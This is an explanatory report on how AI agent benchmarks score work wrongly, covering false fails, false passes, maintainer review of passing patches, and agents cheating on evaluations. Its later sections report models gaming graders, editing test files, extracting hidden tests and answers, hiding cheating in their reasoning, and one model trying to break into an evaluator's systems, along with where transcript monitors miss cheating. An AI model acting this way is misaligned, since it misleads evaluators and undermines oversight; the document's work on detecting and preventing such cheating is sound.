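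Alternative correct solutions are a better test of the scorer. People who have seen the task description but not the human fix or the tests write their own solutions, and the evaluator investigates every rejection. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used blind re-implementations of this kind in its repairs. If a task's tests reject half of all correct solutions, one alternative exposes the fault half the time, and three independent ones expose it seven times out of eight. A model that has memorized the human fix is a poor choice for writing these solutions, because it may reproduce details that the task description doesn't state.

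The lasting fix is to test behaviour without prescribing how the code is organised. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends testing properties that any correct solution should have. For sympy's function, such a test could try every x from 0 to p − 1 and check that the function returns exactly the values that solve the equation. The tests should still cover only what the task requires.

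Looser tests can let bad work through. When *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* relaxed the tests on the tasks it had flagged, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests then passed. Some of those patches could still be wrong, so the 61% is not a false-fail rate. An evaluator should run any repaired test on known bad patches as well as known good ones.

To estimate how common false fails are, the evaluator has to draw a random sample of failed runs and have experts grade them. If the experts find no false fails in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the false-fail rate among failed runs extends up to about 4%, compared with 14% for a sample of 24. The sample should include enough runs from each agent to show whether the scorer wrongly fails some agents more often than others. The experts also need evidence from each run, such as screenshots and the final state of the files.

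Tasks that no agent passes deserve a separate investigation because they are more likely to be faulty. They can also be fair tasks that are too hard for the agents. For example, OpenAI reported no serious fault in about 56 of the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with. Investigating only these tasks will miss an unfair task that one agent passes from memory. Their fault rate also does not estimate the rate for the whole suite, because they were chosen from where faults are common.

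### Automated audits

Reading every task by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving part of the job to language models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and environment settings. The model looks for contradictions among them and cites the relevant lines for an expert to check.

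The team first used BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a suite of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that nine experts had helped validate. It found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the agent is told to write molecules as SMILES, a text code for chemical structure, but the scoring program looks for drug names, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

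The 12 faults don't show how many BenchGuard missed, because the audit itself produced the list. BIXBench, a bioinformatics suite, allowed a more independent test because experts had separately revised 17 tasks in a set of 50. Tu and colleagues divided the experts' revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). Only 11 issues were found by at least three models, so requiring a majority would discard many correct findings.

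The five-model audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for people to sort. The team found evidence of five further likely faults among the findings that did not match an expert revision. In one task, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this problem, which the experts had missed.

Models used to audit tasks can also flag sound ones. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 of the 25 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and nine sound ones. Removing every flagged task, using either model alone, would have discarded between a third and a half of the sound tasks. BenchGuard's findings also need expert review, and Tu and colleagues have not tested it on web tasks or on repository issues like those in SWE-bench. In OpenAI's audit of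 SWE-bench Pro, where the investigating agents could run code in the repository, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases.

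## Scorers that accept inadequate work

A false pass occurs when the scorer accepts a run that lacks the intended property. Some false passes occur because the tests miss a bug. In others, the tests correctly show that the code works, but the user also needs something they don't check, such as code that colleagues can maintain. An agent can also pass by breaking the task's rules, such as by overwriting the tests, and detecting this requires different checks.

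*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty patch that SWE-bench accepted for seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. SWE-bench's test uses data with values missing from both. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails when only x has a missing value.

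One more test would have caught that bug, but tests of what code does can't reveal that a working patch is badly written. Passing a badly written patch is a scoring error only if the evaluation is meant to measure, among other things, whether the project could use the patch.

How much a pass can be trusted also depends on the agent. If a is the false-pass rate, b the false-fail rate and p the agent's true success rate, the share of its passes that are false is

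$$\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+(1-b)p}$$

Suppose a scorer accepts all good work and 10% of bad work. About 19% of passes are false for an agent that truly succeeds on 30% of tasks, compared with about 1% for an agent that succeeds on 90%. A stronger agent produces less bad work for the scorer to accept, although its failures may be harder to spot.

### Bugs that the tests miss

To grade a patch, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human contributor changed when fixing the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another test file covers. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and ran every test in each project. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed. Correcting those verdicts lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

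A project's full set of tests can miss bugs too, so the team had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently. This produced at least one such test for 260 of the patches. One of these patches was for the mathematics library sympy. A user had reported that creating a point with whole-number coordinates raised an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also allowed points that really do have imaginary coordinates.

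A difference from the human fix can also be harmless. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, and adding the patches that only the full tests had caught, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about six points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators report such undecided cases separately instead of counting them as correct or wrong.

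Sometimes the tests would catch a bad patch, but the evaluation software misreads their results. SWE-bench takes the name and result of each test from a text log. When the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, the software recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Yu and colleagues rewrote the code that reads the log, which changed the recorded test lists for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 false passes. They also used a language model to write extra tests, and confirmed by hand that 26 tasks had needed them. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had previously passed. The corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, but the top scores changed little. Amazon's leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with an agent called devlo, which fell from 54.2%.

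*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for the lines of code that the human fix changed or affected. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the human fix, and the team added tests to catch the faulty versions that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), including at least one on half of the tasks. UTBoost's extra tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

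Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while the second-place agent moved to first with 65.4%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean the order had not changed.

These falls don't prove that the new tests are right. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding tests can't increase the number of patches in a fixed set that pass. The new tests might reject good patches as well as bad ones. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the human fix. They revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating the main results. If they leave those 53 tasks as they were, the new tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) and the average score falls by 11.2 points.

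Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The new tests reject all 25, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords. Whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept such a password. But more of the rejected patches seem to have clear faults. When the team examined 100 of them by hand, it attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes.

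SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests, which OpenAI calls "low-coverage tests". In OpenAI's audit, the engineers found them in 9.4% of the suite, while the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The two reviews disagreed more about this fault than about any other.

Both figures are probably too low. The filter chose tasks for review partly because of failed attempts, but weak tests let inadequate work pass, so it could overlook tasks with this fault. Each task is also counted only under its main fault, so the percentages can leave out a task whose tests are too weak in one respect and too strict in another.

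A task suite can be hard for agents and still have weak tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. At the time, the best agent scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro and 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Working code that maintainers would not merge

The March 2026 study in which METR found few false fails was mainly about how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches, including the 31 failed ones that METR used to check for false fails. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the suite's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet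 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issue was open. METR asked them to review each patch as they would any other contribution, without telling them who or what had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a contribution include its own tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

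Maintainers can disagree about good patches too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and used their 68% acceptance rate as a baseline for the agents. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its normalised score is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%}=50\%$$

A score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted the model's work as often as they accepted the human fixes. METR counted patches as rejected if they had failed the tests.

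On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their normalised scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

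The standard error understates the uncertainty in the normalised gap because METR did not include uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%, so it is substantial across this whole range. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which are part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse.

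The maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and gave the human fixes an average of 90%. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch that passed the tests as a success if the maintainer rated it above 80%. The normalised scores were still only about half of the test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap.

The reasons for rejection included both missed bugs and poor quality. Some patches did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied from model to model:

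- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 gained few extra acceptances over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many more of its patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

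A patch that needs tidying and a patch that leaves the bug in place both count as full passes, so the test score does not distinguish between them.

METR also found weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Test scores rose faster than acceptance for Sphinx and pytest, but more slowly for scikit-learn. The gap in scores appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

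False passes can have an even larger effect on a time horizon. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for task length and most of its tasks are of similar length. METR is confident only that scoring by tests greatly overstates the horizon.

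The agents had only one attempt, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on each contribution. The study used one scaffold, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The result still shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that maintainers would merge 60% of an agent's first attempts.

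The study followed up a smaller one from August 2025, in which METR used 18 larger tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge.

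Only four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other problems with code quality. One did not implement the core function correctly. The later study exempted agents from writing tests, which may partly explain why the maintainers in that study accepted some patches.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough because the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also set higher standards than much commercial software needs.

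### Scorers that barely measure the work

Some scorers can pass an agent that has done nothing. The empty agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also passed 6% of its retail tasks, according to Zhu and colleagues. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply would pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the scorer for those tasks only checks whether the reply contains the expected text. WebArena's model judge accepts an empty reply to questions that have no answer.

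Passing an agent that does nothing makes scores hard to interpret. The empty agent's 38% amounts to 19 of the 50 airline tasks, which leaves 31 that require action. Another agent that scores 50% has passed 25 tasks, but anywhere from six to all 25 of them could be tasks that require action. The evaluator can report those 31 tasks separately, but it would be better to require the agent to tell the customer why it cannot make the requested change, since handling forbidden requests is part of the job.

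Other scorers rely on weak evidence of success. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The scorer tests these programs on random numbers but always uses the same array shapes and memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 points. In CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on websites, one type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The scorer checked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by including the command where it never ran. This raised scores by 32.5 points.

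ComtradeBench measured almost nothing about the model. It tests whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a log of its work. On the published leaderboard, agents built on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, while a script that followed fixed rules and used no language model averaged 96.8.

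In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) investigated this result in their own benchmark and found that the scaffold handled retries, cleaning and submission, so the models had almost no decisions to make. They also found that the scorer graded the form of a submission without comparing the data with the true records. For the "correctness" part of the score, for example, it checked whether the number of records matched the number stated in the submission.

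An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1. A submission of invented records scored 0.987, the same as one with the correct records, but adding a contradictory report to the correct records lowered their score by 0.398.

The team tested the scaffold and the scorer separately by running seven models on one task. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so a scorer that checked the true records gave every model full marks and could not show which models could do the work. With a new scaffold that left the decisions to the model, the original scorer gave Llama 3.3 a score of 0.523, although it had submitted no correct records. When the team changed both, scores ranged from 0 to 1.

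### Testing a scorer with bad work

The easiest check is to submit nothing on every task and review any task whose scorer accepts the empty submission. The evaluator can also write a short script that follows fixed rules and compare its score with the agents' scores. A script may legitimately do well on routine work, but if it matches the best models, the suite cannot measure what those models add.

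The evaluator should then submit work that looks right but is wrong. Zhang and colleagues use five submissions: one correct, one empty, one invented, one full of duplicates, and one correct but with a contradictory report. They ran similar checks on two other benchmarks. The scorer for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly, correctly judged all 2,000 submissions. τ-bench's scorer accepted a real successful run and rejected versions of it with a corrupted database entry or a wrong answer, but it passes an empty submission on tasks where the database should stay unchanged. An evaluator who tries bad submissions on only a few tasks can therefore miss a fault that affects other tasks.

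For code, the evaluator can introduce small faults into the human fix and count how many faulty versions the tests reject. This is more informative than measuring how much of the code the tests run, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. When Yu and colleagues added tests to reach more of the relevant lines, agents' average score fell by one further point. It fell by another 3.3 points when they added tests to catch faulty versions of the human fix. Someone still has to confirm that each altered version is wrong, since some changes don't affect what the program does.

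These faults show where the scorer needs more tests, but language models cannot yet reliably write good tests without help. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses tasks from three coding suites to measure whether generated tests can tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best system's tests failed on the old code and passed on the human fix for 59.3% of tasks. The tests also classified every other sampled patch correctly for only 9.2% of tasks. Requiring every patch to be classified correctly is strict, and the correct classifications come from the suites' official tests, which can also be wrong. Still, a new test that separates the old code from the human fix may not reliably separate other correct patches from incorrect ones.

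New tests work best as a scorer if the agent never sees them. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using the results of generated tests. The number of patches that passed those tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number of these that failed a separate set of hidden tests rose from 50 to 64, so most of the added passes were false.

### Expert review of passing runs

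Even very thorough tests cannot measure whether code is easy to maintain or a report is useful. To estimate how often a scorer passes inadequate work, experts need to grade a random sample of passing runs, just as they grade failing runs to estimate false fails. They should judge the work by what its intended use requires and record missed bugs separately from poor quality. Extra tests can catch the missed bugs, and formatting checks can catch some of the quality problems, but the rest will need a reviewer.

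The sample should include known good work, as METR's did, and the experts shouldn't know which patches those are. Suppose they accept 40 of 100 passing patches from an agent. If they would accept all good work, 60% of the agent's passes are false. But if they also accept only 34 of 50 good human patches, the normalised acceptance rate is 40% divided by 68%, or 59%, and about 41% of the passes are false. Both samples add uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the normalised rate runs from about 43% to 80%. An evaluator who needs a precise estimate has to collect more patches of both kinds.

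Known bad work is useful too, because normalisation corrects for experts who are too strict but not for experts who are too lenient. If the experts in this example also accept 10% of bad patches, the share of good work among the agent's passes falls from 59% to

$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.68-0.10}\approx52\%$$

Several experts should grade at least some of the same runs. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches written by older repair programs. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. When experts disagree this often, one reviewer's verdict is weak evidence of whether a scorer wrongly passed a particular run.

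## Runs that pass by breaking the task's rules

Even an expert who reviews an agent's finished work can misjudge the agent's ability. If the agent copied a published fix for a SWE-bench task, its patch is correct and the maintainers have already merged the same fix, but the pass doesn't show that the agent can fix bugs itself. The copying is visible only in the transcript, which records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

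The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has searched its own transcripts for runs that passed by breaking the task's rules. Hamin and Edelman describe the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and divide cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent gets the answer during the run rather than in training. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scorer without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests. Better tests can catch some grader gaming, but not a correct answer that the agent copied.

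Their definition covers any run that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if the agent breaks no written rule and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. CAISI never told agents not to search the internet for answers to its hacking challenges, so the agents that searched disobeyed no instruction. The missing rule matters for judging the model's conduct, but a pass obtained this way is poor evidence of hacking skill whether or not a rule forbade the search.

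### What CAISI found in its transcripts

CAISI used language models to search transcripts from evaluations it had run, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating. One of the suites was Cybench, which has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag.

| Suite | Behaviour | Successful cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
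| Cybench | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Causing the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

CAISI treats these shares as lower bounds because its search may have missed cases. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each, and seven of the 2,490 runs passed by cheating. Five of those seven were from o4-mini and added one percentage point to its score, so the effect on one model can be larger than the overall share suggests. On CVE-Bench, several models passed by cheating on the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks had loopholes.

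Unsuccessful attempts to pass by breaking the rules were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one challenge, and none ever guessed right. All five models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, but the scorer restores the original files before grading, so the edits didn't raise any scores.

Newer models also try to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports attempts by all five models that AISI checked in its hacking evaluations. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing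 capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not get a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

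METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the upper end of the interval was less than five times the lower end. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end is eight times the lower end under the usual rule and nearly 900 times when METR drops the cheating runs. Two of the three estimates are also far above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR distrusts its suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that only five of the suite's 228 tasks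 take people that long. Losing a few runs on long tasks therefore removes much of the relevant evidence.

The usual rule also depends on detecting cheating correctly. Any cheating run that METR missed counts as a success and inflates the 11.3-hour figure, and any honest success that it wrongly flagged lowers the figure. The summary doesn't describe how METR detected cheating or estimate how many cases it missed. To judge the model's capability, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

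### What each scoring rule assumes

The rules differ in what they assume would have happened if the agent had been unable to cheat. Let c be the share of runs that pass by cheating, h the success rate in all other runs, and q the share of the cheating runs in which the agent would have succeeded honestly. If closing the shortcuts would not change the other runs, the agent's success rate without them is

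$$(1-c)\,h+c\,q$$

Counting cheating runs as failures sets q to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping them sets q equal to h, which assumes the agent would have done as well on those runs without cheating as it did on the rest.

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs honestly, fails 40 and passes 20 by cheating. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. The highest and lowest scores always differ by the share of runs that pass by cheating, so the choice of rule barely affects the score when that share is 0.3%. It can change a time horizon (the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%) much more, because a few long tasks largely determine that length.

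Dropping the runs in which an agent cheated can bias its success rate, because the remaining tasks are a selected set. Suppose that in 20 runs on long tasks, an agent succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats 14 times after getting stuck. Dropping the cheating runs gives a success rate of four out of six, or 67%. If the agent could not have solved any of the tasks on which it got stuck, its true rate is 20%, and dropping those runs removed 14 failures from the data. The bias can also go the other way if an agent takes shortcuts on easy tasks that it could have solved. The evaluator can estimate how often the agent would have succeeded without cheating by closing the shortcuts and running the same tasks again.

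Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for a company that wants to know how often an agent will finish work acceptably. This rule cannot show that the agent lacks an ability, because the agent might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent gets the scorer to accept its work. That rate could support a conclusion about real use only where the same shortcuts exist and the agent is free to take them. An ordinary programming job has no hidden answer file to find. In hacking, a real attacker doesn't care about the task's rules, but an agent that takes a server offline without using the specified vulnerability has shown only that it can disrupt the server, not that it can exploit the vulnerability.

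Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", so evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent succeeds. They reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeds may fail if the environment changes slightly. This reply is convincing for shortcuts that exist only because of the test's design, but weaker for methods that would also work outside the test.

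The choice of rule can also change a ranking, because models cheat at different rates. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures this with a suite called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, Muse Spark 1.3 had 39% and Grok had 78%. Rates on an ordinary suite may be very different, but counting cheating as success would favour the models that cheat most.

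### When looking up the answer is part of the job

Evaluators can't treat every search as cheating, because developers routinely look things up. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents used the internet most often to install software packages. Agents on hacking challenges also read documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors. CAISI considers FactorDB legitimate, even though it can supply the answer to one step of a puzzle.

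Looking up an answer is a fault if the answer wouldn't be available in the work the conclusion is about. A maintainer fixing a newly reported bug can't copy the fix from a later version, because nobody has written it yet, so a pass that relies on copying it isn't valid evidence that an agent can do the maintainer's job. But a company using an old version of a library can get the fix from a later one, and installing the newer version may be the best solution.

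For example, suppose an agent can fix half of all bugs unaided, and always succeeds when it can find a published fix. On a suite where every fix is online, it could score 100%. If only 10% of the company's bugs have a published fix, it would resolve 55% of them:

$$0.10\times1+0.90\times0.50=0.55$$

If the company accepts copied fixes, the 45-point difference is suite error, because the suite has too many tasks with published answers. Counting the lookups as failures would not correct this error, because an agent that always searches first would score zero even though it could fix half of the bugs itself. Running the suite offline would give 50%, which is much closer.

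Some suites need internet access. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, allows it but gives a zero to any run in which the agent finds the solution online, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*. To enforce this, the maintainers require transcripts of all passing runs.

### Reviewing the transcripts

Agents can produce far more text than people have time to read, and spot checks easily miss rare behaviour. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using several language models to read every transcript. Each model receives the run's score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on the task suite, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and includes a category for anything else. The model gives its reasons, a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages,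 so that a person can check those messages quickly. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

At first, CAISI's reviewers marked too much as suspect, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People read the marked runs and used the reviewers' mistakes to refine the rubric. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on hacking challenges, where a flag can be hidden in many legitimate places. The reviewers had also struggled to tell whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score.

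A reviewer has to look at what the agent did, because asking it whether it cheated is not a good substitute. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work, which they call log analysis:

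1. Decide which conclusion the review should test. A search for one rare, dangerous action should above all avoid misses. An estimate of how far a behaviour changes scores also has to avoid false flags.
2. Make sure the transcripts contain the necessary evidence. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing all the instructions it received.
3. Refine the rubric by reading examples, then compare its labels with human labels on runs that played no part in refining it.
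4. Compare the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score. A claim that a behaviour caused success needs an experiment.

A longer guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), applies the same approach to Cybench and also begins by defining the purpose of the analysis. CAISI's results on flag guessing show why the fourth principle matters. Counting only the attempts would have made Cybench scores look badly inflated, but no guess succeeded.

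### The reviewer is also a scorer

One objection to having a language model read transcripts is that the model is another scorer nobody has validated. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than completing a long task. A model that is unreliable as an agent could therefore still be a competent reviewer.

Recent tests only partly support this. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six inexpensive models on examples from several public datasets. The best models classified about 93% of all examples correctly. But the share of cheating caught by the four strongest models with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on transcripts with many rounds of tool use than on the other examples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so tool use may not explain the drop.

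Even leading models struggle to find cheating in long transcripts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research. All of them contain cheating, though the team inserted it artificially in 128. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best at identifying the exact commands, with an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. This score is high only if a model finds most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. Identifying the command is harder than flagging the run, so the result doesn't show how often models miss cheating runs entirely.

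Reviewers may also miss shortcuts that their instructions don't describe. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with an agent that reconciled orders with delivery records and could manipulate its own completion score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm. Gemini then reviewed 30 scripted runs in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders, a shortcut the prompt did not name. It usually described this behavior correctly but never flagged it, even when the prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. The study is small and the reviewer is an inexpensive model, but the results suggest that evaluators should use programs to catch known shortcuts and should not rely on a rubric's "other" category to find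 new ones.

People ultimately have to read some of the runs themselves. AISI estimated its reviewer's miss rate by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. This check is useful, but those examples may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found. An evaluator can also have people read a random sample of the runs the reviewer did not flag.

Suppose a reviewer flags 40 of 1,000 passing runs, and people confirm that 30 of them involved cheating. They then read 200 of the 960 unflagged runs and find two more cases. At that rate, the unflagged runs contain about 10 cases, so the reviewer missed about 10 of roughly 40 cheating runs, or 25%. With only two cases in the sample, the 95% interval for the number missed is about 3 to 34, and the miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 53%. When cheating is rare, estimating the miss rate precisely requires reading many unflagged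 runs.

### Closing the shortcuts

Preventing cheating is easier than deciding how to score it afterwards, so the task should state which methods the agent may use. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench limited agents to the files provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target software's source code. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability. They also state that causing the required effect in another way counts as a failure. The clearer rules also made the transcript reviewers more accurate.

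The wording of the instructions can also affect how often agents cheat. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when explicitly told not to. But AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. If some models follow the rules and others ignore them, the scores partly measure obedience unless the evaluator enforces the rules.

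Evaluators should therefore keep the answers and the grading code out of the agent's reach. They can remove later versions of the code from a repository's history, delete leftover solution files and use some tests the agent never sees. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and gives agents in hacking evaluations access only to software packages and approved websites. Such limits make a task less realistic if they also block tools people use on the job, so CAISI still monitors what agents try to reach.

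Evaluators should also check that each task is solvable. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

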